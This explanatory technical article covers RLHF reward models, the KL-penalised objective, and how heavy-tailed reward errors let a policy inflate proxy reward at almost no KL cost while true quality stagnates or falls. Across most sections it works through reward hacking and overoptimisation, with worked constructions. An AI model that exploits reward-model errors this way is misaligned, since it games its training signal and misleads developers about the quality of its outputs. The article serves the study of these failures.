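# Robust Estimation Against Heavy-Tailed Reward Model Errors in Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning

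## How a language model is trained against a learned reward

Reinforcement learning fine-tuning is a stage of training in which developers adjust a language model so that its responses earn higher scores. When no program can check an answer, the scores usually come from a second network, the reward model, which imitates human judgements of quality and sometimes gets them wrong. Robust statistics is the study of estimates that a few outliers cannot move far. The question is whether its methods can stop a language model from exploiting scoring errors that are rare but very large.

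*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual method in three steps. Developers first train a model by imitation to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences between responses and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they have the language model generate responses, score these with the reward model, and shift probability towards the ones that score well. The model at the start of this last step is the reference policy, π0. The model being trained is the policy, π, which assigns a probability to every possible response y for each prompt x.

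### Fitting the reward model

Developers typically build a reward model out of a language model, by adding a small layer that turns its final internal state into a single number, the score r(x, y). Raters never supply such numbers. They see two responses to a prompt and pick the better one, and the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, connects their choices to scores:

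P(y1 preferred to y2 | x) = σ(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point gap gives 73%, and a five-point gap gives 99.3%. Fitting means choosing the network's parameters to minimise −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over all comparisons, which is logistic regression on score differences. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, used a training set of 33,000 prompts. Raters ranked between four and nine responses at a time, and each ranking of K responses yielded K(K − 1)/2 comparisons.

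This loss does not limit the size of a score. Its slope with respect to the gap is −σ(−gap), which shrinks towards zero as the gap grows but never reaches it, so if every rater orders a pair the same way, fitting keeps pushing its two scores apart. The data also barely constrain the size of a large gap, since widening a correctly ordered gap from 10 to 20 points lowers the loss on that pair by less than 0.00005. *ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024) reports that the distribution of scores fluctuated widely during fitting, and adds a penalty that pulls scores towards zero.

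The scores also have no natural zero. If r(x, y) fits the comparisons, then r(x, y) + C(x) fits them equally well for any function C of the prompt alone, because C cancels in the difference. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) treats all such reward functions as one equivalence class and shows that they lead to the same optimal policy. The InstructGPT developers set the zero by convention, shifting all scores so that responses written by their raters averaged zero. A raw score therefore does not measure absolute quality, as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes. Because C can vary between prompts, a response that scores 7 on one prompt need not be better than one that scores 3 on another.

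### Proxy reward, true reward and error

Write U for the score that training maximises, the proxy reward, and V for the true reward, meaning how good the response really is by the intended standard. The difference is the reward error X, so that

U = V + X.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) use this decomposition in *Catastrophic Goodhart* to ask when training on U still improves V. Nobody observes V directly, so experimenters commonly substitute a gold reward, which is the score of a stronger evaluator. For example, in *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained policies against small reward models and graded the results with a larger one. X also has no fixed zero point, because adding a constant to every score for a prompt adds it to every error too. Errors are therefore comparable among responses to one prompt, but comparing them across prompts requires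 fixing the offsets first.

A policy can increase the proxy reward U by raising V or by raising X. Increasing U through X is reward hacking. Overoptimisation is the stage of training when U keeps rising while V, or the gold reward used in its place, falls.

### The KL-penalised objective

Developers usually guard against this by charging the policy for moving away from π0. The training objective is

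maximise E_π[U] − β KL(π‖π0).

Here E_π is an average over the policy's own responses, and the KL divergence is the average of the log density ratio, log(π(y|x)/π0(y|x)), over the same responses. The weight β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. Kwa and colleagues describe the reasoning behind the penalty. A reward model is most accurate on text similar to its training data, so its errors should be small when the policy stays near π0.

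This objective has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π0(y|x) exp(U(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of π0(y|x) exp(U(x, y)/β) over all responses and makes the probabilities add up to one. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, gives a proof that needs no calculus. Taking the log of the formula for π* and substituting it into KL(π‖π*) shows that, for any policy π,

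E_π[U] − β KL(π‖π0) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*).

The first term on the right does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique maximizer. The proof requires Z to be finite, which holds whenever the set of possible responses is finite or U has an upper bound. U is heavy-tailed if the probability of its extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. With such a U and an infinite set of responses, Z is infinite, which is why the penalty fails under heavy-tailed error.

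Three responses to one prompt illustrate the formula. Response A is plain, with V = 0, and response B is better, with V = 1. The reward model scores both correctly. Response C is repetitive nonsense with V = −1, but the reward model gives it U = 5, an error of X = 6. The reference policy produces C only 1% of the time.

| β | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Mean U | Mean V |
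|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| reference policy | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.34 | 0.03 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.84 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 2.76 | −0.23 |

Mean proxy reward rises each time β decreases, while mean true reward rises slightly and then drops below its starting value. This is a small example of overoptimisation. If the reward model had scored C correctly, the optimum at β = 1 would have had a mean true reward of 0.53.

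Large errors do much more harm than moderate ones because the optimal policy's probabilities depend exponentially on the score. Each extra point multiplies a response's probability relative to the others by e^(1/β). At β = 1, raising a response's score from 10 to 20 multiplies that relative probability by about 22,000. The same widening of the score gap barely changed the reward model's loss, so the comparisons constrain scores least where the optimal policy is most sensitive to them.

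### From the objective to a gradient

The formula for π* describes a destination. Computing Z would mean scoring every possible response, so training approaches the optimum in small steps, each estimated from a sample. The policy gradient, the direction in which a small change of the model's parameters raises expected reward fastest, is

E_π[A(x, y) ∇ log π(y|x)].

The factor ∇ log π(y|x) is the direction in parameter space that makes response y more likely. It is weighted by the advantage A, which is how much better y scored than a baseline, so the update makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Subtracting a baseline that depends only on the prompt removes a lot of sampling noise without changing the expected gradient, because ∇ log π averages to zero over the policy's own responses. In this plain form, the weight is unbounded.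 A response with an advantage of 100 gets 100 times the weight of a response with an advantage of 1, regardless of how much of the 100 is error.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm used to train InstructGPT, adds two components. The first limits how far the policy moves while it learns from one batch of responses. For each token (a word or word fragment), PPO computes the ratio ρ of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that generated the batch. It then maximises min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A), where A is the token's advantage and clip restricts ρ to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. A token stops contributing to the gradient if its advantage is positive and ρ exceeds 1 + ε, or if its advantage is negative and ρ falls below 1 − ε. The clip does not limit A, and ρ equals 1 for every token on the first step after each new batch, so an enormous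 advantage affects that step at full size. Because ρ is measured against the policy that generated the latest batch, many permitted steps can also add up to a large change from π0.

The other component of PPO is the critic, a second network that predicts at each token the total reward still to come. This prediction serves as the baseline. The critic is trained to minimize the squared difference between prediction and outcome, so one error of 100 points adds as much to the loss as 10,000 errors of one point. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, found the critic's loss much less stable with raw scores than with bounded ones. They suspect that very large rewards increase the variance of the critic's targets, and that the critic's errors then carry over into the advantages and make updates too aggressive. This hypothesis fits their finding that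 bounding the reward helped less under an algorithm that has no critic.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, is such an algorithm. It keeps PPO's clipped ratio but draws a group of G responses to the same prompt and takes its baseline from them:

A_i = (U_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

Every token of response i receives the same advantage, and the KL penalty enters the loss as a separate term. The DeepSeek team scored 64 responses per question with a learned reward model, set β to 0.04, and made a single update per batch, so ρ stayed at one and the clip had no effect. Subtracting the group mean removes the arbitrary offset C(x). Dividing by the standard deviation is more disputed because it enlarges the advantages on prompts where the scores hardly differ, and a variant called Dr. GRPO omits this step. The KL penalty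 is also optional, and Lambert notes that many developers who train models to reason on checkable problems now omit it.

Under GRPO, a wrong score for one response also changes the advantages of the others in its group. Take four responses with scores 0, 1, 2 and 3, whose advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If the reward model mistakenly gives the last response 103, the advantages become −0.60, −0.58, −0.55 and 1.73. The response that scored 2 is now discouraged instead of mildly encouraged, and the gradient hardly distinguishes among the three correctly scored responses. Shen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Think-Answer Mismatch in LLM Reasoning Through Noise-Aware Advantage Reweighting*, work out the same effect for rewards of 0 or 1, where one wrong label shifts the advantage of every response in its group. They find that the distortion is greatest in lopsided groups,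 such as one with a single success among eight attempts.

### Four places where averaging happens

This process uses an ordinary mean at four points, and a robust estimate could replace it at each one. What counts as an outlier depends on what is being averaged. In a mean over responses, an outlier is a response with an unusual score, while in a mean over reward models, it is a model whose score for a given response is far from the other models' scores.

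GRPO averages over responses to compute the group mean and standard deviation, and then the gradient. A critic trained to minimise squared error also estimates a mean, because the mean is the prediction that minimises that error. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) shows that GRPO's gradient is a U-statistic, an average of one function over all subsets of a given size in a sample. With large groups, it performs as well as a policy gradient whose baseline is the exact expected reward. A robust replacement has to come close to this performance when the scores contain no outliers.

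Each update also averages over prompts, and a prompt whose responses have widely scattered scores produces large advantages that can dominate the gradient for the whole batch. GRPO reduces this imbalance by dividing by the standard deviation, which gives each prompt's advantages the same spread. Dr. GRPO omits this division, so such prompts can still dominate.

Developers can train several reward models and combine their scores. Eisenstein and colleagues built ensembles of five and compared the mean, the median, and the mean minus the standard deviation. Reward scores have no fixed zero, so each model's scores can have a different offset, which can distort the median. Suppose three reward models score a pair of responses 0 and 1, 10 and 11, and 5 and 3. Two of the three favour the second response, yet the median score is 5 for the first and 3 for the second, because the third model's offset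 lies between the other two. The mean avoids this problem because the offsets shift both responses' averages equally. To make medians meaningful, Eisenstein and colleagues added a term to the fitting loss that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

The average over human raters is the hardest to see because it happens inside the fitting of the reward model. InstructGPT's comparisons came from about 40 contractors who agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and the loss pooled their choices regardless of who made them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the absence of rater effects among the assumptions of Bradley–Terry fitting, and notes that real data often violate these assumptions. A robust average over raters requires keeping each rater's judgements separate. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) does this by fitting a separate Bradley–Terry model to each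 user's comparisons. A median over raters then becomes a median over reward models, which is meaningful only after the same correction of offsets.

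## Heavy-tailed reward error and the failure of the KL penalty

The KL penalty protects the true reward only if a policy has to move far from π0 to collect large errors. If the probability of an error falls slowly enough as its size grows, a policy can collect any amount of error while staying almost identical to π0.

### Heavy and light tails

Write F̄(x) for the tail function P(X > x), the probability that a response drawn from π0 has an error larger than x. Kwa and colleagues call the distribution heavy-tailed if

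e^(sx) F̄(x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every s > 0.

The tail F̄(x) of a heavy-tailed distribution eventually exceeds every exponential e^(−sx) with s > 0, however slowly the exponential decays. A light-tailed distribution satisfies F̄(x) ≤ Ce^(−sx) for some positive C and s. The upper tail matters here because training raises the probability of overrated responses.

| Distribution | P(X > x) | x = 10 | x = 100 | x = 1,000 |
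|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Gaussian | roughly e^(−x²/2) / 2.5x | 8 × 10^−24 | 10^−2,174 | below 10^−217,000 |
| Exponential | e^(−x) | 5 × 10^−5 | 4 × 10^−44 | 5 × 10^−435 |
| Weibull, exponent 1/2 | e^(−√x) | 0.04 | 5 × 10^−5 | 2 × 10^−14 |
| Pareto | x^(−3) | 0.001 | 10^−6 | 10^−9 |

The Gaussian and the exponential are light-tailed, with the exponential on the border, while the Weibull and the Pareto are heavy-tailed. The Pareto has the heaviest tail of the four, although the Weibull gives a larger probability at 10 and at 100. The definition of a heavy tail concerns only the far end of the distribution, so comparisons at moderate values can be misleading.

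Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, place distributions on the sub-Weibull scale. A variable has parameter θ if, for some constant K,

P(|X| ≥ x) ≤ 2 exp(−(x/K)^θ).

A Gaussian tail has θ = 2, an exponential tail has θ = 1, and values below 1 allow heavy tails. The condition only bounds the tail from above, so a Gaussian also meets it with θ = 1/2, and the informative value is the largest θ that works. No positive θ works for power laws such as the Pareto. *Sub-Weibull distributions* (Vladimirova, Girard and colleagues, 2019) uses the inverse parameter, 1/θ, which is 1/2 for Gaussian tails and 1 for exponential ones, so larger numbers mean heavier tails. The term "subexponential" is more confusing, because some authors use it for tails no heavier than an exponential and others use it for a class of heavy-tailed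 distributions.

### A large gain at almost no KL cost

In their central theorem, Kwa and colleagues prove that if Q is a heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, then for every target M and every ε > 0 there is a distribution P whose mean exceeds M and whose KL divergence from Q is less than ε. They construct P explicitly in the proof.

Shift Q so that its mean is zero, and choose a number c and a threshold t larger than c. Let P give a total probability of c/t to values above t and 1 − c/t to the rest, keeping the relative probabilities within each part as they were. The mean then rises by

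(c/t − F̄(t)) × (E[X | X > t] − E[X | X ≤ t]).

The first factor is the amount of probability that moves, and the second is the average distance it moves. This distance is greater than t because values above t average more than t and the remaining values average less than zero. The gain is therefore greater than c − tF̄(t). Because Q has a finite mean, tF̄(t) goes to zero as t grows, so this lower bound approaches c.

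The density ratio is constant on each of the two parts, so the KL divergence has just two terms:

(c/t) log[(c/t) / F̄(t)] + (1 − c/t) log[(1 − c/t) / (1 − F̄(t))].

The second term goes to zero because both probabilities inside its logarithm go to one. The first term is at most (c/t) log(1/F̄(t)). Because the tail is heavy, for any s > 0, F̄(t) is larger than e^(−st) once t is large enough, so log(1/F̄(t)) is less than st and the first term is less than cs. Since s can be arbitrarily small, the KL divergence goes to zero, while c, and with it the gain, can be arbitrarily large.

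Errors of size t raise the mean reward by c if they occur with frequency c/t. Each occurrence adds about log(1/F̄(t)) nats to the KL divergence, where F̄(t) is the probability of an error larger than t under the reference policy, so the total is about (c/t) log(1/F̄(t)). (A nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithm is natural.) With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the same gain requires less divergence as the errors get larger and rarer. With an exponential tail, the logarithm equals t and the total stays near c nats. With a Gaussian tail, the logarithm is about t²/2 and the total rises with t.

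To apply this to language models, Kwa and colleagues multiply the probability of each response by a factor that depends only on its score. The reward depends only on the finished text, and a model that generates text token by token can produce any distribution over finished texts, including this one, given the right next-token probabilities. Because the factor depends only on the score, the KL divergence between the original and reweighted policies' responses equals the divergence between their score distributions.

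If the error X is Pareto with P(X > t) = t^−3 for t ≥ 1, errors above t average 1.5t. With c = 10, the gain is therefore about 15 instead of 10.

| Threshold t | Share of responses above t | Gain in mean error | KL divergence (nats) | Largest gain for a standard Gaussian at that KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10 | 14.8 | 1.06 | 1.45 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 15.0 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 15.0 | 0.0024 | 0.07 |
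| 10,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 15.0 | 0.00003 | 0.008 |

The last column is the square root of twice the KL divergence. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves that no policy can gain more than √(2σ²·KL) when the reward under π0 has tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with variance σ². A Gaussian reaches this limit exactly, since shifting its mean by m standard deviations gives a KL divergence of m²/2 nats. This Pareto distribution has a standard deviation of only 0.87, so a difference in spread does not explain the contrast. A gain of 10 requires a KL divergence of at least 50 nats under the standard Gaussian and 7.6 under an exponential with mean 1. Under the Weibull and the Pareto in the first table, the required divergence can be arbitrarily small.

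Mroueh also shows that somewhat heavier, "sub-gamma" tails add a term proportional to the KL divergence to this limit, and suggests that such tails could allow larger improvements. The added term is helpful when the tail consists of excellent responses, but it raises the limit on reward hacking when the tail consists of errors.

The construction does not restrict c. With c = 1,000 and t = 100,000,000, the policy gains 1,500 points with a KL divergence of only 0.0004 nats. E_π[U] − β KL therefore has no maximum for any β, as the infinite normalising constant Z in the exact solution indicated. A stronger penalty does not help, because the policy can always reduce its KL divergence further.

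If the true reward V is light-tailed, a small KL divergence permits only a small change in its mean. Kwa and colleagues combine the two facts to show that when V is light-tailed and errors make U heavy-tailed, there are policies whose proxy reward goes to infinity while their true reward ends no higher than that of π0. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being reliable once people start aiming at it. The word "catastrophic" overstates the result. An earlier post, *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, explains it by analogy with catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses a skill entirely but does not become much worse than random. In the third row of the table, the policy behaves like π0 in 9,999 responses out of 10,000, and all the optimisation has been wasted.

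Other ways of selecting responses need more KL divergence for the same gain. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from π0 and keeps the one with the highest score, and Mroueh bounds its KL divergence by log n − (n − 1)/n. With the Pareto error above, the best of 1,000 responses gains about 12 points at 5.9 nats. Zhang and colleagues prove that under sub-Weibull rewards the gain grows no faster than (log n)^(1/θ), and conclude that best-of-n avoids the severe form of the failure. But the failure returns in their example of a slightly different rule, which takes the largest of n Weibull values with probability c/log n and otherwise picks at random. The information this rule uses, measured by KL divergence, stays bounded, while the expected value of its selection grows at least as fast as (log n)^(1/θ − 1).

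### What light tails guarantee

Kwa and colleagues also prove a converse. If X and V are independent and light-tailed, V has no upper bound, and U has a continuous distribution, then the true reward of the optimal policy goes to infinity as β goes to zero. The exact solution makes the reason visible, because its factor e^(U/β) splits into e^(X/β) times e^(V/β). Under independence the factor for X cancels from the average of V, leaving

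E_π*[V] = E_π0[V e^(V/β)] / E_π0[e^(V/β)].

This is exactly the true reward that a perfect reward model would have produced at the same β. However, some of the KL divergence goes toward raising the error instead of the true reward. If V and X are both standard Gaussians, a KL divergence of 2 nats raises the true reward by 1.41, compared with 2 without error.

The limit as β goes to zero requires an optimum to exist at every β along the way, which a light-tailed error does not guarantee. *Exponential tilting of subweibull distributions* (2024) distinguishes variables for which the average of e^(λ|X|) is finite at every λ from those, such as the Laplace distribution, for which it is finite only up to some threshold. An exponential error with mean 1 is in the second group. Its normalising constant is infinite for every β ≤ 1, so the penalised objective has no maximum there. The converse therefore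 applies to tails that fall faster than every exponential, as the Gaussian's do.

The contrast between heavy and light tails arises even without a KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues show this with a model in which an agent picks at random among responses whose proxy reward is at least t. Their Theorem 5 assumes that X and V are independent, that X is subexponential in the heavy-tailed sense (the sum of two independent errors exceeds a high level about twice as often as one error does), and that the tail of V is lighter than that of X by a factor of more than t. Then E[V | U ≥ t] approaches the unconditional mean E[V] as t grows. Theorem 6 assumes that F̄(t + 1)/F̄(t) goes to zero, which is true of a Gaussian but not of an exponential. Then E[V | U ≥ t] goes to infinity for any independent V with a finite mean and no upper bound.

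Both results depend on how much higher quality raises a response's chance of passing the threshold. A response with V = v needs an error of at least t − v to pass. With the Pareto error and a threshold of 1,000, having V = 2 instead of V = 0 raises the chance of passing by 0.6%, so selection hardly favours quality. With a standard Gaussian error and a threshold of just 10, the same increase in V multiplies the chance by about 80 million.

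### Weak and strong Goodhart's law

The exponential case falls between these theorems, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) work it out in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They take a true reward spread evenly between 0 and 1 and add an independent exponential error. Once the threshold is high enough, a given difference in true reward changes the chance of passing by the same factor however much further the threshold rises. The average true reward of the selected responses therefore reaches a plateau, at about 0.90 if the mean error is 0.1 and at 0.58 if the mean error is 1. From there on, the correlation between proxy and true reward among the selected responses is zero. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this the weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation neither helps nor harms.

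The strong form, in which further optimisation does harm, appears when the error follows a power law instead of an exponential distribution. If the error density is proportional to x^(−b), responses with true reward v that pass a high threshold t have an average proxy reward of t + (t − v)/(b − 2). This average falls as v rises because worse responses need larger errors to pass, and a power-law error that exceeds a level does so, on average, by an amount proportional to that level. Proxy and true reward therefore become negatively correlated among the selected responses. In a numerical example, the average true reward first rises, then drops sharply, and ends at the average of unselected responses, in agreement with Theorem 5.

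If the true reward also follows a power law and has a heavier tail than the error, the correlation between proxy and true reward among the top responses tends to one. If the error has the heavier tail, the harm may not appear until selection is extreme. El-Mhamdi and Hoang consider a case where the density falls as x^(−7) for the true reward and x^(−3.5) for the error, and the error is 1/256 as variable as the true reward. They find harm only when selection keeps about one response in four million, so tests at ordinary levels of selection would not detect it.

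A fall in correlation to zero among the top responses does not show that their average true reward has stopped rising. The same fall occurs when the true reward and the error are independent Gaussians, although the average true reward then rises without limit. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this case benign. In the weak form, the average true reward stays below its maximum, and in the strong form it sinks to its minimum. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises these results as a progression from benign to weak to strong as the error's tail becomes heavier relative to the true reward's, an ordering that depends on the two being independent.

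### Would training find these policies?

An existence proof does not establish which policies gradient descent will reach. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the policies in their proof are only one family among those with high proxy reward. They think training would more likely increase the proxy reward and the KL divergence together, which leaves room for the true reward to rise too.

Sampling is a further obstacle, because the policy gradient reinforces only responses that the policy produces. In the Pareto example, π0 produces an error above 1,000 once in a billion responses. The largest error in ten million samples would typically be around 200. That is enough for a milder version of the same policy, which produces errors above 200 once in 20 responses and gains 14.9 points at a KL divergence of 0.6 nats. A developer who looked at the scores would also notice a value of 200 where the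 average is 1.5.

A model with a limited context window can produce only finitely many texts, so its scores have a maximum and their distribution is, strictly speaking, light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues therefore count a distribution as heavy-tailed in effect if it reaches sufficiently large values and a heavy-tailed model describes it well over the range it covers. The KL penalty for exploiting a single text indicates how large those values must be. Suppose π0 produces the text with probability q, the reward model overrates it by B points, and the policy comes to produce it with a much larger probability α. The policy gains about αB in reward, and its KL divergence from π0 is about α log(α/q), so the exploit raises the penalized reward when B is greater than β log(α/q). At β = 0.05, an error of 10 points is enough to offset the penalty for a text whose original probability was e^−200.

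Cutting off the tail also changes which policy is optimal. Suppose the Pareto error is cut off at 1,000 and the true reward V is an independent standard Gaussian. At β = 1 an optimal policy now exists, but it is far from π0. It produces nearly the largest possible error on almost every response, which raises the proxy reward by about 1,000 at a KL divergence of about 26 nats. The true reward still rises by 1, as it would without any error, because V is independent of the error and β is fixed.

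A limit on the KL divergence removes that protection. Suppose the developer allows 7 nats in the same example. The true reward could rise by 3.7 if the reward model had no error, but with the error, the best policy for the proxy uses nearly all 7 nats to exploit errors, and the true reward rises by about 0.02. Developers often impose such a limit in practice by adjusting β during training to hold the KL divergence near a target. Kwa and colleagues consider a true reward near zero likely under a limit, and illustrate this with a policy that can adjust the quality of its responses, how often it hacks, and how severely. At a fixed divergence, making the rare hacks more severe adds more proxy reward than improving the ordinary responses.

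They describe another dangerous setup, in which the developer applies a bounded function, such as a sigmoid, to the average reward E[U] and still subtracts the KL penalty. Once the average is high, raising it further adds little to the bounded term, so the best way to improve the objective is to reduce the KL divergence toward zero. The heavy tail allows this without losing proxy reward. Bounding the score of each response, rather than the average, rules out this failure.

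### When error depends on quality

Theorems 1 to 3, which establish the failure, do not assume that X and V are independent. The reassuring results, Theorems 4 and 6, do, and so does Theorem 5. Kwa and colleagues concede that real reward models seem to violate the assumption. An identity in Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, shows what takes its place. At the KL-penalised optimum,

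E_π*[V] − E_π0[V] = Cov_π0(V, e^(U/β)/Z).

The second argument of the covariance is the density ratio. True reward rises if the responses whose probability grows most tend to be good, and falls if they tend to be bad. In the earlier example with three responses, the overrated nonsense response has a density ratio of about 50 at β = 1. It contributes −0.64 to the covariance, which outweighs the other two contributions and brings the total to −0.51.

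Even light-tailed errors that average zero at every level of quality can cause selection for high proxy reward to favor mediocre responses. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true quality, V, is a standard Gaussian. The error is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. A proxy reward above 10 can come from a response with V above 10, which has probability 8 × 10^−24, or from a mediocre response with a large error, which is far more likely. Responses selected at this threshold have an average V of about 0.57, compared with just over 10 under a perfect reward model.

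The paper gives 0 as the limit of the true reward as selection becomes stricter. The limit is actually 1, because the threshold still favours the better responses among the mediocre ones. The conclusion still holds, since the limit would be infinite under independence. If the noisy range instead runs from −2 to −1, the true reward tends to −1, which is below its initial average of 0. The true reward of the KL-penalised optimum also tends to −1 as β goes to zero.

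Heavy-tailed error removes even that floor. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a true reward V with no lower bound and an error with mean zero and the same variance at every level of V. Only the shape of the error distribution changes, with the heaviest tail where V is lowest. Selecting for a high proxy reward then drives the average true reward to minus infinity. Checking the reward model's bias and variance at every level of V would not reveal the problem.

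The form of the dependence matters as much as its presence. Majka and El-Mhamdi first let V and X be jointly Gaussian with any covariance, assuming that V has the larger variance. For a high threshold t,

E[V | U > t] ≈ t × (Var V + Cov(V, X)) / Var U.

The numerator is the covariance of V with U. Under their assumption it is always positive, so the true reward rises without limit as the threshold increases. Without that assumption it can be negative. For example, if Var V = 1, Var X = 4 and Cov(V, X) = −1.5, the true reward falls by 0.25 for each unit increase in the threshold. But such a proxy is negatively correlated with quality before any optimisation, and a simple test would detect this. If optimising a jointly Gaussian proxy raises the true reward at first, it continues to do so, so this kind of dependence cannot produce overoptimisation.

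In their other case, worse responses tend to have larger errors. The true reward V is exponential with mean 1, and a response with true reward v has an error above x with probability exp(−v(x^(b−1) − 1)), for x ≥ 1. Across all responses, the error has a Pareto tail, P(X > x) = x^−(b−1). Among responses with errors above x, the average of V is also x^−(b−1). Optimising the proxy therefore pushes the true reward towards zero, its minimum, and does so faster when the tail is lighter. Among responses with errors above 10, the average true reward is 0.01 if the tail falls as x^−2 and 0.001 if it falls as x^−3.

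Majka and El-Mhamdi list this as the general outcome for a light-tailed goal with heavy-tailed error, but one example is not enough to support that claim. They built the coupling so that the rarest errors belong to the worst responses, and a different coupling could reverse the ranking. The example does show that a lighter tail is not always safer.

Dependence between error and quality may also explain why two experimental results seem to conflict. Kwa and colleagues sampled scores from open reward models and found them consistent with light tails. Their theory predicts no overoptimisation when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, yet Gao and colleagues (2023) had observed it against small reward models. Kwa and colleagues suspect that training policies towards high error brings out features that raise the reward model's score but lower the true reward. Removing extreme scores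 would not correct such errors, because they can cause overoptimisation without being unusually large.

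## Whether real reward models have heavy-tailed errors

Nobody can observe the reward error directly, so researchers infer it from other measurements. It helps to distinguish three tails. The score tail is how often responses from the reference policy get extreme proxy rewards. The error tail is how often the proxy reward exceeds the true reward by an extreme amount. The tail under optimisation describes responses from a policy that training has already pushed towards high scores.

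Heavy-tailed scores need not mean heavy-tailed errors, since a few responses might really be that good. Light-tailed scores are better evidence that the errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues point out that heavy-tailed errors could produce light-tailed scores only if the true reward were also heavy-tailed and cancelled them, which they consider unusual. In either case, the tail of the sampled scores doesn't show what a search will find, because a search can reach responses that the reference policy would never produce in any sample of practical size.

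### Estimating a tail from a sample

The Hill estimator measures how slowly a power-law tail falls. If P(X > x) is proportional to x^(−a) above some threshold, the log of the ratio between a value and the threshold averages 1/a. The estimator takes the k largest values, uses the next largest as the threshold, and computes

(1/k) Σ log(x(i) / x(k+1)), with x(1) the largest value and the sum running over the k largest.

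For a Pareto error with a = 3, the estimate should settle near 0.33. For a Gaussian or exponential variable, it drifts towards zero as the threshold rises. Researchers therefore plot the estimate for many values of k and look for a range where it stays roughly constant.

A quantile plot shows the sorted scores plotted against the values expected in a sample of the same size from a reference distribution. If the reference is exponential, a straight line indicates an exponential tail, an upward bend indicates a heavier tail, and a downward bend indicates a lighter one.

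The exponential plot is the more relevant test here, because a heavy tail is defined as one that decays more slowly than any exponential. The Hill estimate also drifts towards zero for the Weibull distribution with exponent 1/2, which is heavy-tailed and for which the KL penalty fails. The largest of 16,000 draws from this distribution would give an estimate of about 0.2, still falling. A Hill plot with no level stretch is therefore evidence against a power law, but it does not rule out other heavy tails.

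The Hill estimator is also hard to apply to reward scores because it uses ratios, and the scores have no fixed zero. For example, top scores of 12, 11 and 10.5 above a threshold of 10 give an estimate of 0.11. Subtracting 8 from every score and from the threshold raises the estimate to 0.44, although the reward model's preferences stay the same.

Small samples can also mislead. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) examined scores from a toxicity classifier, using a tail index that is positive for power laws, zero for exponential-type tails and negative for tails with a hard upper limit. With 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a language model's inputs seemed to raise the index from 0.69 to 0.97. That sample had only 100 values above the threshold, and the difference of 0.28 was about one standard error. A goodness-of-fit test did not reveal the problem. With 30,000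 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009.

The scale of the scores also made tails look heavy when they were not. Zhou obtained indices of 0.9 to 1.2 from the classifier's probabilities, which would mean very heavy tails, but probabilities cannot have heavy tails because they are bounded between 0 and 1. After converting the probabilities to log-odds and fitting the top 1%, Zhou found indices between −0.18 and 0. Reward models already score on a log-odds scale, because the Bradley–Terry formula turns score differences into probabilities, so this artefact should arise mainly when someone rescales the scores to a fixed range.

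### Scores of ordinary responses

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each of two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model from the OpenAssistant project and Starling 7B-alpha. The OpenAssistant model's scores looked roughly Gaussian. Starling's scores were harder to interpret. Their tail was heavier than a Gaussian's, the exponential plot contained an outlier, and the Hill estimate stayed near 0.20 at the highest values but fluctuated elsewhere.

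Random tokens are a poor stand-in for a reference policy, so they also had Llama 7B-chat write 16,000 short texts, each starting from five random tokens, and scored those with Starling. The scores were skewed left, the Hill plot never levelled off, and the exponential plot bent downwards. This is fairly good evidence of a light tail over the range these samples cover. Pooling texts with different openings makes the evidence a little stronger, because a mixture of Gaussians with different spreads has a heavier tail than a single Gaussian, and the pooled scores still looked light-tailed.

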